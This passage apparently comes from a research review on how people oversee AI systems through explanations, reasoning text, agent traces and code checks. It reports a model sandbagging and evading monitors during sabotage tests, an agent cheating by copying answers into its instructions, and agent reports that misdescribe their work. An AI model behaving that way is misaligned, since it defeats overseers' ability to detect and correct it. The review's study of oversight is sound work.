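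The other suggested reason is information overload, since people busy looking at coefficients might not have noticed how few bedrooms there were. The third experiment, in which the coefficients did no detectable harm, fits both explanations. People priced all twelve apartments before seeing any model, so they had already looked at each layout without distraction, and the number on the screen was their own first estimate.

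The fourth experiment tried to separate the two explanations. Participants weren't asked to guess the model's prediction, so they had no such guess to anchor on, and half of them saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, participants shown the model's coefficients still did worse than those who weren't, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, both groups corrected the price more, and the difference between them mostly disappeared.

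The overload explanation predicts this result, but the test is not very demanding. The message also included a request to take the layout into account, which might have removed the difference whatever its cause. For example, people may have noticed the layout but found the high price more convincing because it came from a sensible-looking formula. Asking them afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had would have been more informative.

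Two coefficients also seem too few to overload anyone. If the amount of information were the problem, people shown the eight-feature formula should have been clearly worse at catching mistakes, but the researchers found no strong effect of the number of features. The longer formula did seem to make other tasks harder. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

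Which explanation is right may not matter much in practice, because both suggest telling the overseer which cases are unusual and asking for her own estimate before she sees the model's. Pointing out unusual cases is difficult when nobody knows in advance what they look like. The researchers could write their warning only because they had designed the apartments to fool the model.

### Predicting complex models from explanations

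Most models are too complex to display in full, so researchers have developed ways to explain individual predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations improve simulatability, or people's ability to predict a model's outputs. They used one neural network that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from a person's record whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

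They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, an existing method, lists the words or facts that pushed a prediction one way or the other, with a weight for each.
- Anchor, also an existing method, gives a rule under which the model will very probably make the same prediction again.
- The prototype method shows which stored example the model found most similar to the new case.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small changes that would reverse the prediction.
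- The composite method combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, they studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted what the model would do if some of the words or facts changed, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so participants could not reliably predict its output just by working out the right answer.

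The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw explanations. Before seeing them, people were right 63 per cent of the time for reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. The last two columns divide the same answers by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
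| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on incomes and the prototype method on altered inputs, were statistically significant. Hase and Bansal treat both as clear evidence that the methods work, which seems too strong. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gain could also have come from practice. But most margins of error were around nine or ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement.

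An explanation can leave out what people need to know to predict a model's behavior. In one case, the model had called a review positive, and Anchor gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The altered review said "teary" instead. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave people no basis for predicting the model's output on the altered review. The model's prediction changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were right.

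Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them. People gave the composite method some of the highest ratings for showing why the model had reached its prediction, but it did not clearly help them. The study also did not find that people were more likely to be right when they rated an explanation highly.

Other tests of simulatability have also had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes two studies. In one, highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about it. In the other, people found some explanations useful for predicting a text model's output, but they saw only the explanation, which may have given the output away.

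### Later experiments on explanations

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept a model's answer. This is closer to an overseer's job, but the results are not much more encouraging. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarizes several of them. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same in 2025 for explanations written by language models, though people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Bo and colleagues tested several ways to stop people relying too much on a language model. These reduced overreliance, but people did not get better at relying on the model only when they should.

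Visible workings can also make people reject good answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that first detect features people can name, then use those features to classify a picture. An exploratory analysis suggested that when people saw the model get a feature wrong, they sometimes rejected a correct classification. This rarely happened when they could correct the feature. The statistical evidence is thin, partly because no trial had more than two feature errors, but the result is plausible, since people may treat a wrong step as a reason to reject an answer rather than to check it.

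Telling people about the task may be more useful than telling them about the model. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 people decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants also saw the weather, the satellite positions and the angle of entry. Before receiving the advice, these participants made the same choice as the AI about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 to 85 per cent for the others. After receiving it, all groups agreed with the AI about 90 per cent of the time.

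Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the information reduced over-reliance on the AI. But the AI was always right, so people who changed their minds to match it were making a good decision. The experiment does show that people formed better judgements of their own when they knew more about the conditions on Mars. It could not test whether this would have helped them catch a mistake, because the AI made none.

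### Reading a language model's reasoning

Reasoning text seems a much better explanation than a list of weights because anyone can read it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they sometimes or often review reasoning text.

A model's written reasoning can mislead an overseer in two ways. The supervisor might misread the invoice agent's remark about transposed digits as a note about a partial delivery, which a clearer display or some training could fix. Or she might read the remark correctly, but the real cause of the edit was a hidden instruction in the supplier's file that the text doesn't mention. She could then still be wrong about what the agent will do tomorrow, however carefully she read the text.

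*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests how well people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text influence later ones. The researchers used text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written while solving school arithmetic problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

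The researchers then showed 80 people the text up to a chosen sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They asked which of the four, if deleted, would make the model write something different at that point, and showed the beginning of what it would write instead. Only one answer was right. Each person answered 50 questions.

On average, participants answered 29 per cent of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Nobody reached 50 per cent. Scientific education, experience with AI and spending longer on a question did not help. On half the questions, at least 50 per cent of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40 per cent of those questions.

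One of the questions shows why the test is so hard. In the problem, James runs sprints of 60 metres. The model's text contains a restatement of the problem, a remark about breaking it down step by step, and later a statement that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting the restatement changed nothing, presumably because the model still had the problem itself, even though the later statement seems to depend on the restatement. Deleting the remark about breaking the problem down did change what came next.

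People who score low on such questions may still be able to follow the arithmetic. The test measures changes in the next sentence, not in the answer, and an overseer seldom needs to know which remark prompted another. A low score matters more when she tries to work out from the text why the model did something. The experiment then gives good reason to distrust her reading, and it doesn't suggest that agreement among her colleagues makes that reading more reliable.

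Accuracy also differed greatly between the models, which the average doesn't show. People got 38 per cent right on DeepSeek-R1's text and 21 per cent on Qwen3's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that people were following a consistent but wrong idea of how the text worked. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference may be due more to the particular questions than to the models.

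The finding still seems to rest on one experiment with human readers. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides a partial check without testing people. It compares the logical links between steps in a model's text with measurements of how much each step affected later ones, and finds that they do not match. The little agreement it did find came mainly from how far apart the steps were. If this mismatch is general, the text may lack the information people need, and poor reading may not be the problem.

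### Errors and trust

Finding a mistake in the text is easier. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors that the researchers had planted in GPT-5's written solutions. Some solutions had one wrong step and others had none. Each solution came in six formats, including ordinary step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems.

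With ordinary step-by-step text, people found the incorrect step 95.5 per cent of the time and falsely reported an error in 7.7 per cent of the correct solutions. With the plan format, they found the incorrect step 57.1 per cent of the time and falsely reported an error in 19.2 per cent of the correct solutions, but it was still the most popular format overall. The largest group preferred the series of smaller problems for locating errors, though that format produced the most false alarms, at 20.8 per cent.

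Each person judged each format only once, so the false-alarm figures depend on very few answers. They could represent, for example, 2 mistakes out of 26 for ordinary text and 5 out of 24 for the smaller problems. The advantage of ordinary text over the plan in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously. In both cases, the planted error appeared in what people read. If an agent had left its edit to a purchase order out of its reasoning, people could not have found the edit by reading that reasoning.

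Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and mostly couldn't check them. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
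|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, can be calculated from those two acceptance rates and was slightly higher than with two-sided arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. The groups are too small to say much about either comparison. The improvement in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 has a margin of error of about 0.5.

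As in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, people got better at accepting correct answers but not at rejecting wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, the two-sided arguments look more promising, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

The gain from reasoning text may also have depended on how unsure people were. Among those who said they did not know how to solve a problem, 58.9 per cent of judgements were right with the text and 46.7 per cent without it. Among those who said they knew the answer, 63.6 per cent were right with the text and 80.0 per cent without it. This fits the idea that extra access helps most when the overseer is uncertain. But probably few people said they knew the answer, and the uncertainty came from people's own knowledge of the problem rather than from how often the model failed.

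People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they felt they understood its reasoning. When they said the reasoning text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87 per cent of answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Perhaps the text was more often confusing when the model was wrong, which would make confusion useful evidence of an error.

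### When the text leaves out what drove the answer

These experiments would matter less if reasoning text often omitted the real cause of an answer. Turpin and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, showed in 2023 that reasoning text can misrepresent the factors that determine a model's prediction. Palod and colleagues note that the developers of the best-known commercial models seem to show users a summary instead of the reasoning text, so those users may learn even less about those factors.

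Some of a model's written reasoning may come too late to affect its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated how likely a model was to give each possible answer after every step of its reasoning. Often the model settled on an answer in a single step, well before the text ended, and the remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the text by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. An overseer might therefore read a long check of the model's work that had no effect on the answer. But a genuine check that found no error would also leave the answer unchanged, so this doesn't prove that the later steps were only for show.

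The influence of written reasoning on a model's answer also seems to vary from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which altered steps in thousands of correct solutions by a small model, concludes that the difficulty of the task affects this influence. An overseer who found the reasoning informative for one kind of invoice therefore can't assume it will be equally informative for another.

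OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI system, can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning text. Astra's system card, a longer technical document, describes the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

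OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what it can do but not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flags depended on Astra's reasoning text as well as its actions, some of the drop could have come from text that revealed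 less rather than from better behaviour.

Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Astra uses a looped design, in which the model passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. This lets it do more work without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Whether that happens depends partly on whether the companies agree on a standard for keeping reasoning readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged OpenAI to help create one.

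## Users checking a computer-use agent from its trace

A computer-use agent carries out tasks in a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling much as a person would. Along with the answer, users usually get a trace that lists the agent's steps, often with the model's explanations and screenshots of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, run mainly by Microsoft Research, of how well people find an agent's mistakes from its trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

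### The aquarium passes

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. One was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and would visit four times a year. Once the agent has found the prices, it only needs to do simple arithmetic.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three of the affected participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. A guessed price in a tidy calculation is a silent defect, similar to the ones programmers had to find in code in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026).

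The agent also made choices that participants had not thought to specify. It assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The aquarium's prices also varied by day. Three people noticed this; one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so they might have counted more failures under a stricter standard.

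Some people had enough information to be suspicious but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another, ordering pizza, read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. That line was probably the model's description of its work. A trace can therefore mix an action log with reasoning text, and a user who treats both as a factual record may be misled.

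### Three ways to summarize a trace

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited text justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to the evidence.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

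In the second study, participants used each design to judge finished tasks. They could click part of a summary to see screenshots with the relevant information highlighted, and they could always open the full trace. For each design, two answers were wrong and one was right. Participants also ranked all four displays from 1 (best) to 4, though only eight ranked them for checking.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions | Full trace |
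|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% | Not tested alone |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% | Not tested alone |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s | Not tested alone |
| Average rank for preference | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 3.00 |
| Average rank for checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

On average, people thought the full trace was the best display for checking, but liked it least. These opinions don't show which display actually helped them. Preferences also varied widely, and each display was one person's favorite and another's least favorite.

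The gap between the list of requirements and assumptions and the flowchart in catching wrong answers looks large, but it rests on few judgements, with 15 of 23 correct for the list and 9 of 23 for the flowchart. Each design also had its own tasks, and some wrong answers were probably easier to spot than others. For example, one wrong answer shown with the list was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in Manhattan offered classes before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt before reading any summary.

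The scoring was also uneven. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers decided during the study to accept this response for some tasks. It counted as correct for both of the agent's wrong answers shown with the cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The score for the cited text may therefore be slightly too high.

People also spent about a third longer on each answer when they had the list. They consulted the original trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. Some said the list was hard to relate to what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this difficulty might have encouraged people to think harder. If so, making the list easier to follow could reduce its advantage.

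### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers linked the list to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer, could search the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

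| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives roughly 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means the time fell.

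Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 means there is about a 68 per cent chance that a randomly chosen catch with the new interface would be faster than one with the ordinary trace. If confidence also follows a bell curve, there is about a 73 per cent chance that a person who missed an error with the new interface would be more confident than one who missed an error with the ordinary trace.

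Neither result is firm. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Both calculations also treat every judgement as independent, although each of the 12 people made several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The accuracy figures amount to 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the whole improvement came from two right answers that people rejected when they had the ordinary trace. People "found errors faster" only in the sense that they took less time to find the errors they caught. As in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, a better display did not help them reject more wrong answers.

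More worryingly, people using the new interface were no less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence averaged 4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones, compared with 3.6 and 5.1 with the ordinary trace. An employer could therefore have sent low-confidence cases to a second checker with the ordinary trace, but this would not have worked with the new interface. Ratings from 1 to 7 can show this difference, but they can't measure calibration, which requires percentages. The comparison is based on only 11 missed errors with each interface, so another study would need to confirm it.

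People often checked whatever was easiest to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. This is a poor way to find omissions. One task asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The correct answer had three names, but the agent gave only one. Someone who checked the evidence for that name would have found nothing wrong. One participant said they could check particular facts, but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

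### Why a sensible process is persuasive

In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done the same thing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues believe this is an important reason people miss errors, and that summaries of the process can make it worse.

The aquarium task shows how this could happen. A sensible person would look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of those steps would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or made it up. The plan is sound in both cases, so a user who approves it hasn't checked the answer.

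Visible evidence can be persuasive for a similar reason. One participant wrongly accepted an answer after seeing the information they would have relied on themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes other research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said.

A list of assumptions counters this habit by showing the agent's choices as well as its steps. A user who reads "assumes the family does not live in Washington State" can check it against what she knows about her family. She probably wouldn't think to ask where the agent assumed they live while looking at a list of websites visited. Users leave many such choices open without realizing it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites studies in which language models made consequential choices about chart design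 without users noticing.

The list also showed when the agent had failed to find something. One participant preferred it for this reason and said that the other designs conveyed confidence with little basis. The accounts supervisor would learn much more from an entry such as "assumed that the order for €4,280 contained a typing error and changed it to €4,820" than from a flowchart in which the agent opens an invoice, finds the order and compares the amounts.

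The evidence for this explanation is mostly people's own accounts of their decisions. Some participants in the third study cited a reasonable plan when they were right, and some did so when they were wrong. Looking at the plan can help, since several people in the second study caught errors by noticing that a step was missing or insufficient, but it is a mistake to check only the plan.

An overseer can make the same mistake with a list. One participant in the third study accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The list could also repeat the agent's false claims, because the researchers ticked any requirement that the trace recorded as met. They suspect that the green ticks contributed to people's misplaced confidence. To find out whether the assumptions and the ticks have opposite effects, a future experiment could give everyone the same wrong answers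 but show some people the assumptions without the ticks.

### Finding information and noticing a fault

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report a clearer improvement from a better display. Eight people answered questions about the traces of a research agent. In some runs the agent was training an image classifier, and in others it was improving the instructions for a medical question-answering system. Each person read one trace in AgentGUI, which separates different kinds of activity and shows how long each step took, and another in the agent's standard dashboard. Both displays contained the same categories of information.

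People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 with the dashboard. They also answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80 per cent with the dashboard, and reported less mental effort. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from one person who scored 50 per cent with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard average would have been about 84 per cent.

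The questions required people to look up facts, such as which files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time, and included hints about where to look. They mostly tested perception, Endsley's first level of awareness. The Microsoft participants had a harder task because they had to work out what might be wrong before they could look for it.

In one run, the research agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the instructions it was supposed to improve, which violated its task. It scored 100 per cent on the practice questions but 42 per cent on the final test. A person could correctly answer questions about the agent's files and timing without realizing that it had cheated. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have noticed the cheating without a question that pointed to it.

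In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a task closer to the one in the Microsoft studies. Fourteen people checked a web agent's answers and corrected any that were wrong. They could always see the agent's steps. For half the tasks, software also selected the web pages that supported the answer, reopened them with the agent's search settings, and highlighted the evidence.

| | Standard display | HANSEL |
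|---|---|---|
| Average time when the final answer was right | 168 s | 130 s |
| Final answers that were right | 75% | 82% |
| Wrong agent answers that people corrected | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

People became faster and more confident, as in the third Microsoft study, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were correct. This gives some independent support to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' explanation.

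Better displays may save time simply because most of a trace is irrelevant to the answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs by web agents and judged that only about three of every twelve steps were needed to verify the result. If those steps are highlighted, users don't have to search for them, but they still have to recognize when one is wrong.

### What the comparisons leave out

These experiments compare ways of displaying a trace. None had a group that saw only the agent's answers, so they can't show how much the trace adds. They also didn't vary how often the agent failed. In the third Microsoft study and the HANSEL study, half the answers were wrong, and the researchers had asked participants to check the answers. These participants had much more reason to be alert than someone whose agent is usually right, and several participants in the Microsoft study said they would put less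 effort into checking in everyday life.

The Microsoft researchers also wrote the summaries and highlighted the evidence by hand. In a real product, software would have to do this, and it would make mistakes. HANSEL's software, for example, found 86 per cent of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, but about a fifth of the pages it selected were not relevant. An assumption can be harder to identify than a page because the agent may never have written it down.

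An agent's own report is not a good substitute for its trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined thousands of coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* and found that the agent's final report mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report listing them all would be as long as the log. More troublingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. The measure is coarse because a typical report contained only four claims. But if the pattern is real, reports may make the process look more orderly in the sessions where the user most needs to know what changed.

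Checking during the task could help users catch a bad assumption before the agent acts on it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes organizing the agent's actions by goal instead of by time, so users can see which part of their request each action serves. But watching an agent work is difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly.

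*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action was visible. Interviews and observations suggested that, besides having the controls, people had to recognize when a decision was needed.

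## Programmers supervising a coding agent

Programming is a convenient setting for studying oversight because researchers can plant an error in code and then test whether the overseer removed it. *Looks Fine to Me* reports such an experiment, in which 36 people, most of them self-described intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent.

In each task, participants asked the agent to write one function, and the agent put the code directly into their file. They could not submit the work until it passed a set of automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a defect that the checks did not catch, and two failed the checks, with a comment explaining what was wrong.

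In every task, participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so only the visibility of the failure varied. Participants could not hand in code that failed the checks, which made visible failures hard to ignore. Silent defects were easy to miss, and participants fixed only 28 of the 71 (39 per cent) for which the researchers had a result.

The faulty code was on the screen, so missing information can't explain why people failed to fix it. In one task, a function was supposed to merge overlapping room bookings. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the function also merged back-to-back bookings. Only 1 of 12 people fixed this defect, while 9 of 12 fixed the easiest one.

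Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Feeling careful and being careful

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they have checked the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
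- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running it on new examples or asking the agent about it.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign of effective oversight. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where they missed a silent defect. In the first round of three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

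Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but mainly for comparing one person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager therefore couldn't use these ratings to tell which of two programmers checks more carefully, but might learn something by asking one programmer which piece of work she had checked least. Even this is uncertain, because participants rated themselves after each task, and finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

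The measure of effective oversight also does not account for false alarms. A participant who needlessly rewrote correct code would not score any worse, so the results show how many defects people fixed, but not how well they told faulty code from sound code.

### Where checking broke down

One task asked for a function that calculates how much each member owes from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so if a member paid $40 and then got it back, the function would give a total of $40 instead of zero.

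A participant could find the defect by reading the code, or by testing a charge with an equal refund and realizing that $40 was the wrong answer. She then had to correct the code and confirm that the correction worked. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal the defect. Testing a cancelled charge would be more sensible, but it would miss the defect because the function handled cancellations correctly.

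This was the easiest of the six silent defects. Across all six, the 43 failures break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

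In 29 of the 43 cases, people never tested a risk specific to the task. Clearer test results might have helped the five who misread the evidence, but most people had no such evidence. Gaube and colleagues' framework for oversight describes an overseer who looks for cues that something is wrong. Here, people who didn't spot the mistake in the code had no cue until they thought of the right test.

People fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4 per cent) in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 (27.8 per cent) in the first. They went beyond the required checks in about 91 or 92 per cent of cases in both rounds, but recognized the defect in 54 per cent of cases in the second round and only 31 per cent in the first. Their checks had become better targeted, and they interpreted the results better.

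Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. One participant said this made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. The feedback may therefore have caused the improvement, but practice could also explain it, since every participant received the feedback. Confidence on the silent defects barely changed, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

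### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent. This would fit the earlier experiments on complacency, in which people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing.

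The sample is too small to establish this. Each person had the same order of conditions in both rounds, so the 11 cases came from only six people, and a few weak programmers could have produced much of the difference. Even if the cases were independent, 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 41 per cent. For 12 in 24, the range is about 29 to 71 per cent.

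The researchers' main test, which accounted for repeated results from the same people, gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. The two groups together fixed 13 of 35 defects, but elsewhere the paper reports that 40 per cent of silent defects that followed a visible failure were fixed, which would be 14 of 35. If the smaller group made the extra fix, it would have fixed 2 of 11, and a standard test that treats the cases as independent would give a p-value of about 0.14.

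The researchers call the finding suggestive. A larger experiment could vary how many correct tasks follow a visible failure and measure how quickly people stop checking. People fixed 39 per cent of all silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 per cent of those that came after, so there is no sign yet of a lasting benefit.

### Pauses, eye movements and heart rate

The most promising signals in the experiment that an employer might use to detect poor checking automatically were also the simplest. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent 62 per cent of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they didn't.

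Careful people probably stopped typing to read and think. But anyone who finds a defect also has to correct it, so some of the extra time may have resulted from finding defects. Pauses in typing are also harder to interpret outside a laboratory. In interviews before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

Eye tracking was less useful. On average, people's eyes paused 147 times per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect and 167 times in tasks where they didn't. But the eyes of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other paused about seven more times per minute in the task where they succeeded. An employer who treated a steady gaze as a sign of careful checking could therefore misjudge the same person from one task to the next.

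Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not reliably distinguish success from failure, or faulty code from correct code. They mostly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on. A pulse sensor in the eye-tracking glasses produced data too noisy to use. The researchers averaged the measurements over whole tasks, which could have hidden a brief reaction to a suspicious line of code.

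### What developers inspect at work

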